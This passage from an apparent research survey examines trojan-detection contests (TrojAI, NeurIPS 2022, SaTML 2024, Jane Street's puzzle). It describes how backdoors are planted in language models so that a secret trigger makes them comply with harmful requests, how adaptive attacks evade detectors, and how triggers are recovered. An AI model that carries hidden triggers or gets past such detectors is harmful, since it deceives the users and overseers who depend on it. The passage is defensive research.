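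*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports a similar result for TRACE, a defence for models that locate objects in images. An attacker with full knowledge of TRACE could partly evade it, but the attack then lost much of its effect.

This trade-off arises with detectors that monitor a model in use because they look for the change in behaviour that the trigger causes. That change is the purpose of the trojan, so an attacker cannot remove it without removing the trojan. In the contests, however, detectors had to judge a model without seeing the trigger. Unless they could reconstruct it, they had to rely on by-products, such as a shift in the weights, that the trojan may not need. In the 2022 evasion track, entrants reduced MNTD to chance with little loss of attack success, keeping the ASR above 97%.

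Recent tests of detectors that judge whole models have had mixed results. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a detector for models that process both images and text, and tests it on 75 trojaned models at each of several strengths of an adaptive attack. The attack success rate stayed above 97.5% throughout, and at one of these strengths the detector still caught 97.5% of the trojaned models. The detector looks for similarity in how the model represents triggered inputs internally. This similarity may be hard to remove from a trojan that sends all triggered inputs to the same target.

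*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports more success for the attacker. It tested two adaptive attacks on its final-layer detector, with 240 trojaned image classifiers trained for each, and both evaded the detector to some extent. One attack reduced the models' accuracy and ASR more than the other, and the detector still caught some of the models trained with it.

In all four cases, the people who built the detector also designed the attacks on it. They knew its weak points better than outsiders would, but they had less reason to persist than the entrants in the evasion track, who competed for prizes and could test new networks on the organisers' server five times a day. A failed adaptive attack shows that one way of evading a detector did not work. The evasion track invited many people to look for other ways, and the winners' networks left MNTD doing no better than guessing.

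## Recovering the planted trigger

Detecting a trojan in a model does not require knowing what triggers it, and inputs other than the planted trigger can also produce the target. Since 2022, several contests have asked entrants to do more than decide whether a model is trojaned. Entrants have usually been much better at producing the target than at identifying the trigger the attacker planted.

### Target classes and patch positions

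In two tracks of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, entrants received networks known to be trojaned and had to identify either the target class or the trigger patch. Each track had 500 networks with published answers, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final test, split evenly among the four image datasets.

The organisers scored the predicted patches by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true patch, divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose the true patch is a square of 6 by 6 pixels, and the prediction is the right size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The squares share 4 × 4 = 16 pixels and together cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56, so the IoU is 16/56, or about 29%. A 12 by 12 square that contains the whole patch has an IoU of 36/144, or 25%.

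Mazeika and colleagues report these results for the leading teams and the baseline detectors:

| Entry | Target class correct | IoU of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 28.1% |
| Exness | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| ABS | 41.6% | – |
| MNTD | 28.6% | 5.5% |

Guessing would give the right class about 6% of the time, because the networks had 10, 43 or 100 classes. The winning patch predictions usually overlapped the true patch, whereas MNTD's often missed it altogether.

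The target class is easier to find partly because a search can identify the right class with the wrong patch. Mazeika and colleagues note that planting a trojan can inadvertently create several working triggers, so a perfect IoU may not be achievable. They had trained the networks to behave normally when the patch was wrong, which should have reduced this problem. IoU also doesn't measure whether a predicted patch works, so a patch in the wrong corner would have scored zero even if it sent every image to the target class.

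### One model with a thousand trojans

The 2023 language-model challenge measured whether a recovered trigger worked and whether it matched the planted one. Entrants had the target strings for all 1,000 trojans in the model and submitted 20 guesses for each of the 80 targets whose triggers were secret.

Both metrics use BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine-generated text matches a reference text. BLEU calculates the share of the generated text's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for its two-, three- and four-word sequences, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It penalizes generated text that is shorter than the reference.

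Reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) is the average BLEU score between the target and what the model produces when it receives a guessed trigger. Recall compares the guesses themselves with the planted triggers. For one target, with planted triggers Y and guesses X, it is

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where the sum runs over the planted triggers y, and the maximum picks the guess x that comes closest to each of them. The final figure is the average over all targets.

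Suppose the target is "The museum opens at noon on Sunday" and the planted trigger is "my neighbour paints wooden boats on rainy days". Someone guesses "my cousin paints wooden boats on sunny days". Six of the guess's eight words occur in the planted trigger, as do three of its seven pairs, two of its six triples and one of its five runs of four. The BLEU score is (6/8 × 3/7 × 2/6 × 1/5)^(1/4), or about 0.38. Three guesses might turn out like this:

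| Guess | Model's output | Match with the planted trigger | Match with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| my neighbour paints wooden boats on rainy days | the target | 1 | 1 |
| my cousin paints wooden boats on sunny days | a remark about boats | 0.38 | 0 |
| noon museum )) opening tell Sunday | the target | 0 | 1 |

An entrant who submitted only the last guess would have a REASR of 1 and a recall of 0.

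Maloyan and colleagues compared several search methods on the smaller of the two contest models, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They used PEZ, GBDA and UAT as baselines.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts with an arbitrary string of tokens. It uses gradients to list promising replacements for every position, tests a random sample of them, makes the best single replacement and repeats. One team found that the search went much faster if it started from a trigger that already worked for a different target, even when the two targets and their triggers were unrelated. The team therefore kept a growing pool of working triggers as starting points. Most entrants got a REASR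 close to 1, some with simple evolutionary searches that did not use gradients.

According to Maloyan and colleagues, sentences drawn at random from a distribution like that of the published triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts this baseline at about 0.14. Random sentences score this high because BLEU gives credit for common words and phrases, and because only the best of 20 guesses counts for each planted trigger. The winning team's recall was about 3% of the way from chance to a perfect score if chance is 0.14, and no better than chance if it is 0.17. The other methods did worse than random sentences, probably because their searches produce strings that look little like sentences.

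The contest ranked entries by the average of recall and REASR, which was 0.577 for the winning team. An entry with the winner's REASR and the recall that random sentences achieve would have scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

### Unintended triggers

The searches missed the planted triggers because many other inputs, which Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers, also produced the targets. A search that scores strings only by how strongly they produce the target will not settle on the planted trigger unless it is a local optimum, meaning that every small change to it weakens the effect. In the organisers' practice models, the planted triggers were not local optima, and a search easily found better strings. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, where improving on the planted triggers took more steps but was still often possible. Maloyan and colleagues also tried several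 other measures of a good trigger, and none singled out the planted ones.

A model can have a very large number of unintended triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10⁶⁷ strings of 15 tokens. If only one in 10⁵⁰ produced the target, more than 10¹⁷ strings would still work, and their effect alone would not show which one the attacker chose.

Entrants therefore did not detect the planted triggers. They did not detect the trojans either, since the organisers had told them that the model was trojaned and what it would output. A REASR of 0.987 means that they could make this model produce 80 chosen strings. Their success would be evidence of a trojan if the same search failed on a comparable clean model, but the contest did not include one.

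Maloyan concludes in the thesis that developers should prioritize controlling their training data, because auditing a finished model is so limited. This is sensible advice for developers, but it does not help customers who receive only the finished model. Maloyan also suspects that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, but the experiments cannot confirm this because they used only the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

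### Exact recovery in aligned language models

A 2024 contest at the SaTML conference produced much closer matches. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers to refuse harmful requests. To plant a trojan, the organisers added a secret string to 25% of the requests and marked the harmful answer as preferred. Each model learned to refuse harmful requests generally but to comply when its own string followed the request.

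Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. They did not need a particular output, and the rules banned strings that always led to the same one. A separate reward model, a network trained to rate how safe an answer is, scored the answers to 2,300 hidden questions. Lower scores meant more harmful answers. Twelve teams submitted valid entries, and these were the results for the three that won prizes:

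| String added to the question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

Mitka recovered the fourth model's trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly, and the fifth's, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", except for the exclamation mark. TML's string for the fourth model shared no tokens with the planted trigger but had a stronger effect. The contest rewarded stronger effects, so TML's string scored higher than the exact trigger on that model.

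The two teams had searched for different things. Mitka looked for traces of training in the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. All five models came from the same base model, and a planted token had appeared unusually often in the training of only one of them, so its embedding had moved further in that model than in the other four. For the fifth model, this comparison picked out the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had announced that some triggers were readable English without spaces, which helped Mitka guess that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

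TML used a similar comparison on other models, keeping only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most changed in every pairing with another model. For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 tokens out of 32,001. The number of possible five-token strings fell from about 3 × 10²² to between 39 million and 916 million, few enough for a random search that replaced one token at a time and kept improvements. For the fourth model, however, TML noticed that the refusals were nearly always worded alike, and used gradients to find tokens that made this wording less likely. This method selected tokens only by their effect, and the trigger TML found with it was an unintended one.

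Unlike an unintended trigger, a planted one appeared in the model's training data. A method that looks for signs of training can therefore recover the planted trigger even when other strings work better. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* also has this advantage, since it begins by extracting poisoned examples that the model has memorised.

The SaTML teams had unusually good conditions for this approach. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same origin and different trojans. They also poisoned far more of the data than necessary, since an earlier version of the attack had succeeded with 5%. A trigger that appears less often in training should change the embeddings less.

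### Triggers that people can recognise

For some triggers, an exact match matters less than the general idea. If a photograph of any fork sets off a trojan, a defender needs to learn that forks are the trigger, and the precise pixels are unimportant. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, tested this kind of recovery on an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network had 16 trojans of three types:

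- Four patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network classify any image as a bullfrog. Their attack success rates (ASRs) were 92% to 98%.
- Four styles that changed the texture of the whole image. A jellybean texture, for example, turned a piggy bank into a ruler. Their ASRs were 82% to 100%.
- Eight natural features, such as a fork that made the network output "cicada". Their ASRs were only 18% to 43%.

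The organisers published the triggers of 12 trojans. For each, entrants produced ten pictures or captions meant to reveal the trigger, and 100 people tried to pick it from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. With the best method from an earlier study by the organisers, people chose correctly 49% of the time, and an entry by Yun and colleagues beat that. Across the earlier study and the contest, several methods helped people recognise all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but the style triggers remained difficult.

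A defender would have to name a trigger without a list of options, which is much harder than choosing from eight. The contest's other task was closer to this. Entrants knew the target classes of four more natural-feature trojans and had to name the triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two teams identified all four, two identified three and one identified a single trigger. The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct.

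Both perfect entries compared the trojaned network with clean ones. One, TextCAVs by Angus Nicolson, converts the name of a concept into a direction in the network's internal activations and measures how strongly a step in that direction affects the output for the target class. If a step towards "carrot" affects the trojaned network's output for "drum" but not a clean network's, a carrot is a likely trigger. For the other, Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to make patches that pushed the network towards the target class without resembling that class. They also looked for classes that the trojaned network confused with the target more than clean networks did.

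These results are encouraging because the four secret trojans were weak, with ASRs between 18% and 40%. But TextCAVs can only test concepts that someone has thought to include. The team asked a language model for words related to the ImageNet classes, which works for triggers like spoons and chairs but might not for more obscure ones.

### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle that put entrants closer to a defender's real position, because they knew neither the triggers nor the targets. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes three trojaned versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights, though few could afford to run the models. They could also query the models through an interface that returned replies and internal activations. A warm-up model with 7 billion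 parameters was based on the public model Qwen 2.5.

About 15 people found the warm-up trojan, three found both the trigger and the behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the trojans in the other two. tushard reports these figures in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, citing Jane Street's update after the contest. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the target was the golden ratio spelled out in English words. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, written as a grid of "O" and "." characters, and the model responded by working out the next position. The Game of Life is a simulation on a grid in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours.

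Entrants could find the warm-up target without the trigger by exaggerating what fine-tuning had done to the model. In a thread started by fremko, *Warmup task*, one entrant subtracted the public model's weights W₀ from the warm-up model's weights W₁ and multiplied the difference by a factor α:

W(α) = W₀ + α(W₁ − W₀)

Setting α = 0 gives the public model, and α = 1 gives the warm-up model. At about α = 2, the model began to introduce itself as Claude, Anthropic's assistant. At about α = 5, it mostly repeated digits of the golden ratio, whatever the prompt.

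Knowing the target, zxsimon and a friend ran GCG and found several strings that produced it, including "(pi extraordinarily" and "pi" followed by a jumble of other tokens. They learned that the trojan had something to do with pi, but none of their strings was the planted trigger.

The planted trigger may hardly have worked, and unintended triggers may have worked far better. Jane Street acknowledged that the trojan was broader than intended and often activated when a prompt merely mentioned pi. An entrant then tested six lengths of the digit string, including the official 15 digits, and posted the results in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread that ricsonc opened for Jane Street. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 sampled replies, and never when the model always chose its most likely next token. A prompt about filling in blanks, which did not mention pi, activated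 the trojan reliably. This was one person's test, and a difference in formatting could have affected the results.

Entrants made many false discoveries in the large models. tushard found that the first model wrote an insecure password check if its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) was "Current year: 2025." Without that line, it wrote a safer version. The effect disappeared if tushard removed the colon, moved the line into the user's message, or changed the year to 2026, but it remained with 2030. The official trigger was the Game of Life grid, even though the password behavior looked exactly like the result of a planted trigger, with a precise condition and a harmful outcome.

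zxsimon ran more elaborate checks. Exaggerating the large models' fine-tuning suggested that each had a favourite word to repeat ("ODE", "Secret" and "REF"), and GCG found strings that set off the repetition. The same search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3, and it also failed when zxsimon looked for one model's word in another model. These checks were good evidence that fine-tuning had caused the behaviour. They could not show that Jane Street had intended it, and for the first model the guess was wrong. zxsimon had expressed doubts about it from the start. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, listed all three large models as solved, which the official outcome contradicts.

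Comparing a model with a clean one distinguishes a trojan from the general weaknesses of that kind of model, but not from side effects of the fine-tuning that planted the trojan. Jane Street's list of false positives included odd replies to "hello claude", jailbreak-like outputs and German text from the third model.

### What a defender needs the trigger for

A customer who only has to accept or reject a model does not need to recover the planted trigger, because good evidence of a trojan is enough. Sometimes even who caused the behaviour is secondary. For example, a model that writes insecure password checks when told the year is unfit for use as a coding assistant, whether or not anyone planned it.

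The planted trigger matters more to someone who has already been using the model. They can search old inputs for it to see whether anybody has set off the trojan, and block it in new ones. It may also give some idea of what the attacker wanted. A working substitute is little use for these purposes. For example, a filter that blocked TML's string for the fourth SaTML model would let the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", through. Blocking only the planted trigger is not always enough either. For Jane Street's warm-up model, a filter for the first 15 digits of pi would miss most of the inputs that set off the trojan.

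A defender can try to repair the model by training it to behave normally on a recovered trigger. This may also disable the planted trigger if both act on the same part of the network, but none of these contests tested that. One round of repair was not enough to disable the nine squares that Wang, Yao and colleagues planted as triggers.

A defender also has difficulty checking whether a repair has worked. The planted trigger may still produce the target even when the recovered string no longer does. Contest organisers can test the planted trigger because they chose it. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, held in July 2026, published a cryptographic commitment to the answer in advance. A real attacker would keep the trigger secret, so a defender could not calculate recall or measure the attack success rate remaining after a repair.

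## Clean models that behave as if trojaned

Searches for a planted trigger often find other inputs that produce the same output, as they did in the 2023 language-model challenge. Such inputs also exist in clean models. A natural trojan is a weakness in a clean model that behaves like a planted trojan. Adding one pattern or feature to many different inputs gives the same wrong output for most of them. A detector that finds a natural trojan will probably report the model as trojaned, and contest organisers will count the report as a false alarm.

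### Cows, grass and football fields

An adversarial example usually fools a network on one input, whereas a natural trojan works on many. The two overlap, because an attacker can compute a single alteration that fools a network on most images.

A learned shortcut is a feature that a network relies on because it happened to accompany a class in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. This is only a shortcut if the network just makes more mistakes on cows photographed on a beach, but it becomes a natural trojan, with grass as the trigger, if adding grass to pictures of horses reliably makes the network classify them as cows. In another of their examples, an army builds a football field on its base to hide it from a network that has learned to associate playing fields with schools in aerial images. The TrojAI evaluators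 who studied such cases in image models prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, whereas the trojans it constructs work only for someone with a secret key. Most contest trojans are less exclusive, because someone other than the attacker could recover a trigger such as the yellow square by trigger inversion.

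### Whether the detector has made a mistake

Suppose an honest developer trains a traffic-sign classifier on unaltered photographs. A detector then reports a trojan because it finds a small patch that makes the classifier label 85% of all signs as "speed limit".

A buyer who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model gets the wrong answer from the detector and may drop an honest supplier because of it. But the detector is right that someone could exploit the model, since an attacker with a copy of the classifier can run the same search, print the patch and stick it on a stop sign. The patch would be about as reliable as the yellow square in *BadNets*, which worked 90% of the time.

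Some trojans are partly natural and partly planted. *TABOR* (2019) describes an early insertion method that finds a natural trojan in a model and then strengthens it by retraining. An attacker who raised a patch's success rate from 85% to 99% this way would have tampered with the model, even though most of the weakness was already there.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a detector can tell whether a model was tampered with. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted trojan from a naturally occurring feature. Their result concerns defenders who hold the training set, and a buyer with only the finished model has even less information. By assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data, they build a detection algorithm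 with guarantees. That assumption is reasonable for an attack meant to work nearly every time, but clean data also has a strongest feature, so finding one does not prove tampering.

### False alarms in the early rounds

Most teams could not get an AUROC above 0.80 in TrojAI's second round. *EX-RAY* (2021) traces many of the false alarms in that round to natural triggers. ABS and Neural Cleanse both flagged one clean model because its natural trigger was about as small as the planted ones. This can happen when two classes look alike, since a small change is enough to turn one into the other.

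A scanner must search for large patterns to find large planted triggers, but this makes false positives more likely because large patterns that change the output are also easy to find in clean models. With the size limit at 3,200, ABS could flag more than 400 of 552 clean models (over 72%).

EX-RAY, the method that the paper proposes, checks whether a reconstructed trigger uses the features that normally distinguish the two classes:

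1. Take clean images of the original class and the target class. Find the smallest set of internal neurons for which swapping the activations between the two groups also swaps their classifications.
2. Do the same for images of the original class with and without the trigger.
3. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, treat the trigger as natural.

Reese and colleagues explain this with two men, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. A patch that makes the model classify Alex as Brian by imitating Brian's nose is natural by this test, while a yellow square with the same effect is not. Adding the check improved ABS's accuracy by 17% to 41% and Neural Cleanse's by 25%. An attacker could presumably exploit the check by planting a trigger that resembles the target class.

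### Clean models that several detectors flagged

To find natural trojans more systematically, the TrojAI evaluators looked for clean models that misled several teams. They took each team's best entry in a round, provided its cross-entropy was good enough, and applied a threshold of 0.5. A clean model became a candidate if at least half of these entries called it trojaned. Adding up their counts for the first 12 rounds by type of task gives these totals:

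| Task | Rounds | Clean test models | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 1–4, 11 | 518 | 27 | 5% |
| Text | 5–9 | 1,080 | 89 | 8% |
| Object detection | 10 | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| PDF malware | 12 | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| Total | 1–12 | 1,730 | 126 | 7% |

The share in individual rounds ranged from 1% to 14%. In the second round it was only 3%, despite the many false alarms that *EX-RAY* describes. The best entries may already have filtered out most natural triggers, or different detectors may have flagged different models.

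To check whether the candidates had anything in common, the evaluators compared them on each training setting with 10,000 random groups of clean models, each group containing as many models as there were candidates. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. Adversarial training shows a network deliberately altered inputs with their correct labels so that it learns to resist such alterations, and the candidates had trained on larger alterations than other clean models. The candidates in round 5 had also trained on larger alterations, and half of the 36 had trained on the same dataset of the 11 used, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews.

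The link with adversarial training is surprising because this training should make natural trojans rarer. Reese and colleagues write that natural triggers are common when developers don't use it. A more likely explanation than natural trojans is that strong adversarial training changes a clean model in ways that lead detectors to misclassify it. The evaluators also found that adversarial training was associated with how well detectors recognised trojaned models. The pattern did not appear in every round, and detectors classified many clean models with strong adversarial training correctly.

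The candidates are therefore clean models that detectors often misclassified as trojaned. These errors are weaker evidence of natural trojans than a working trigger, so a separate test was needed to show that the models had them.

### Patch attacks on clean and trojaned models

The evaluators ran that test on the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. For each model, they optimised a patch to make the model give signs from a randomly chosen class the same wrong label. They tried three patch sizes in the background and three on the sign, with five attempts at each. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as did the polygons that the organisers had used as triggers.

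Large patches in the background had a high attack success rate (ASR) on almost every model, because the network treated the patch as the main sign. With small background patches, the median ASR for a model was usually below 20%. Small patches on the sign succeeded more often, though their ASR varied.

Clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable on average. The trojaned ones were slightly more resistant, except that a few small patches on their signs had an unusually high attack success rate (ASR). Many of these patches were the planted trojan. Among patches with an ASR above 80%, 73% led to the planted target when the class under attack had a planted trigger, compared with 18% when it did not. Most of the recovered patches also looked like the original triggers. Once the evaluators removed patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and trojaned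 models disappeared.

They also replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise and unfamiliar traffic signs. Black squares and noise had no effect in the background at any size. On the sign, small patches of noise and small unfamiliar signs almost always had an ASR below 10%. The natural weaknesses therefore depended on the exact pattern, and covering part of the picture rarely triggered them.

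Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, because they work nearly 100% of the time. Apart from patches that had recovered a planted trojan, no small patch on a sign seems to have worked more than 80% of the time. (Their sentence appears to be missing a "not".) They also conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the program's metrics. The evidence for this is limited, since round 11 had only one candidate among its 108 clean models, too few to show much about whether vulnerable models cause more false alarms. Elsewhere in the report, they write that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives.

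A trojan detector also has to judge the trigger it reconstructs, which may work less well than the planted one. In object-detection models, patches in clean models can have an attack success rate above 50%, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often reached only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each object to distinguish these patches from planted triggers.

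*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) suggests that natural trojans are a more serious problem. It reports 315 of them in 56 clean models downloaded from the internet, an average of 5.6 per model. Scanners designed for planted trojans found at most 65. According to the paper, natural trojans are as dangerous as planted ones. Its search covered natural counterparts of most published attacks, whereas the TrojAI test covered only patches, in models that the organisers had tried to make resistant, so the paper's figures are probably a better guide to ordinary downloaded image models.

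### Measuring shortcuts in satellite images

The TrojAI evaluators also tried to measure shortcuts without searching for a patch. They trained a network on a collection of over a million satellite images and checked whether its errors depended on location, cloud cover, month or time of day. For images of one class, they calculated

z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p is the error rate on the n images with some attribute, p′ is the rate on the n′ images without it, and p\* is the rate on all of them. If the network misclassifies 60 of 200 cloudy images and 200 of 1,000 clear ones, z is 3.1. A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual by chance.

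For military facilities, z was −14.3 when the evaluators compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others. They had tried many time windows and kept the strongest result, but that alone could hardly produce such a large value. It is less clear how much the network's errors changed, because z also grows with the number of images. In the cloud example, ten times as many images with the same error rates would raise z from 3.1 to 9.9. The places photographed at that hour may also have differed in other ways. The evaluators call the analysis exploratory and left the comparison with detectors' false alarms for later work.

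### Little evidence on language models

Nobody involved in TrojAI measured how many clean language models have natural trojans. Reese and colleagues include a study titled "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but its experiments examined planted trojans and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a text.

One model, a trojaned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from the 2024 SaTML contest, refused to help rob a bank but agreed when the prompt ended with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The trigger received a large share of the attention, but part of that share may be an artefact, because the trigger is seven tokens long and the researchers seem to have added up the attention to all of them. They also compared a clean 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with two trojaned copies, whose triggers were "thick" and "seriously". On five prompts per trigger, each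 word received more attention in the copy trained to react to it than in the other two models.

The study concludes that natural trojans are generally harder to detect than planted ones and that a similar analysis could next be done on naturally trojaned models. Its experiments included no natural trojans, so they don't directly support either conclusion. The method would also be hard to use to search for trojans, because it requires a prompt that already contains the trigger.

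A more recent test shows how much false-alarm rates can depend on the definition of an alarm. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) rates models as "clean", "suspicious" or "backdoored". It rated three trojaned models "backdoored" and five clean ones, including Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B, "suspicious". It had found oddities in the clean models, such as unusual reactions to rare tokens, but had not linked them to any harmful action. Its false-alarm rate is zero if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm and 100% if "suspicious" also counts. With only five clean models, even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

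### How organisers keep the labels clear

Labelling a contest's models as trojaned or clean means little unless the two kinds clearly differ. TrojAI's organisers made their triggers specific by adding decoys to the training data. If a red polygon was supposed to make the network mistake one kind of sign for another, they also put the polygon on other signs and kept the correct labels for those images. The network then had to learn the exact combination of polygon and sign, rather than react to any polygon.

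The organisers also excluded models that did not meet their standards. In the August 2023 question-answering round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on both its normal task and its trojan. In the April 2024 language-model round, it had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and every trigger needed an ASR above 95%. The program ended with 28,235 leftover models, more than the 19,264 in its datasets. Some were simply extras, but NIST warns that the leftovers may be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose.

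Excluding inaccurate clean models from a contest can understate a detector's false-alarm rate in practice, because detectors easily mistake ordinary errors for trojans. If a detector flags 5% of well-trained clean models and 50% of badly trained ones, its false-alarm rate would be 5% in a contest with only well-trained models, but 9.5% in a public library where one clean model in ten is badly trained.

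The minimum ASR also contributes to the gap between planted and natural trojans. If organisers accept only planted triggers that nearly always work, those triggers will be more reliable than natural ones. The natural-feature trojans in the 2024 SaTML interpretability contest worked far less often than many patches that the TrojAI evaluators found in clean models. Weak planted trojans are also useful for testing whether detectors depend on this gap.

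### Safety checks and provenance checks

Reese and colleagues see a benefit in natural trojans, because some methods developed for the program can help find and fix safety flaws. A carmaker has good reason to want to know about a patch that hides stop signs, whether or not someone planted the weakness. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* suggests hardening models against natural trojans, and reports that defences aimed at planted trojans, such as pruning neurons, are largely ineffective against natural ones.

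The same warning is a distraction for an agency that wants to know whether someone has infiltrated its supplier. Planted trojans are probably rare among the models it buys, so even a modest false-alarm rate would make most alarms false. If ordinary image models have five or six natural trojans each, a detector that reported them all would flag nearly every model, and the agency would learn almost nothing about the supplier. The carmaker could still use the results to compare models, provided the detector also measured how well each trigger worked.

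TrojAI scored entrants on how well they distinguished trojaned models from clean ones, so an entrant whose detector found a real weakness in a clean model got a better score by ignoring it.

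## Transfer to insertion methods a detector has not met

Contest organisers know how they planted their trojans, and entrants usually get some examples to work with. Someone who downloads a model has no idea which insertion method an attacker would have used, so a contest score helps them only if it carries over to unfamiliar trojans. The downloaded model may be more or less like the ones the detector's developers worked with:

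1. It is a new model from the same contest round.
2. It comes from another round with the same task.
3. Its trojan has a new type of trigger, or the attacker planted it in a new way.
4. It has hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

Detectors performed well on new models from the same round but much less reliably on models from other rounds and on new insertion methods. Hardly any models exist for testing detectors on behaviour that nobody planted.

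### New models from the same round

Reese and colleagues looked for overfitting in TrojAI's February 2021 image round by running teams' submissions on the training, test and holdout sets. A detector that has memorised its training models scores much higher on them than on hidden ones, and one tuned to the leaderboard scores much higher on the test set than on the holdout set.

They found signs of memorising but not of tuning to the leaderboard. After a poor first attempt, a team from Purdue and Rutgers made three submissions that did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. SRI's last submission also did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones.

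Test and holdout scores were similar, even though teams could submit about twice a day. This evidence comes from a few teams in one round, but it agrees with what NIST concluded from the first round's holdout results. Stacking several detectors improved results on the test models, but how well the improvement held up on the holdout models varied. A combination has more settings to adjust than a single detector, so it can overfit more easily.

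A good holdout score is still weak evidence that a detector will find trojans inserted in other ways, because the organisers build the hidden models in the same way as the training models. For the April 2024 language-model round, NIST describes the hidden models as coming from "an identical generating distribution". A detector can do well on such models by learning the organisers' habits, such as how long they train each model.

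### Detectors from one round on models from another

The evaluators also ran detectors submitted to three image rounds, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on models from one another's rounds. They could not mix tasks, because a detector written for image classifiers cannot process other kinds of models, such as object detectors. The table summarizes the results as described by Reese and colleagues.

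| Detectors from | Team | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue–Rutgers | good | slight success | poor |
| August 2020 | SRI | good | slight success | slight success |
| December 2020 | ARM–UCSD | poor | good | poor |
| December 2020 | SRI | slight success | fairly good | slight success |
| December 2020 | Purdue–Rutgers | good for several entries | good | poor |
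| February 2021 | SRI | poor | poor | good |
| February 2021 | Purdue–Rutgers | good for some entries | fair for some entries | good |

Most detectors did well only on the round they were built for. The exception was the Purdue–Rutgers team, whose later detectors worked on more rounds than its earlier ones. The evaluators count this as a success for the program.

This success is limited because the team could practise on the older rounds. TrojAI published each round's training models with labels, so by February 2021 everyone had examples of the August and December trojans. Running an older detector on newer models is a fairer test of transfer. The table has seven such results, and none shows more than slight success. The Purdue–Rutgers team learned to handle each new round while still handling the earlier ones, but its December detectors failed on the February models.

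The evaluators measured these results by cross-entropy, which may make transfer look worse than it was. Some detectors may have ranked the unfamiliar models fairly well but given them badly calibrated scores, although a good ranking would not help somebody with only one model to check.

### BAIT on a revised round

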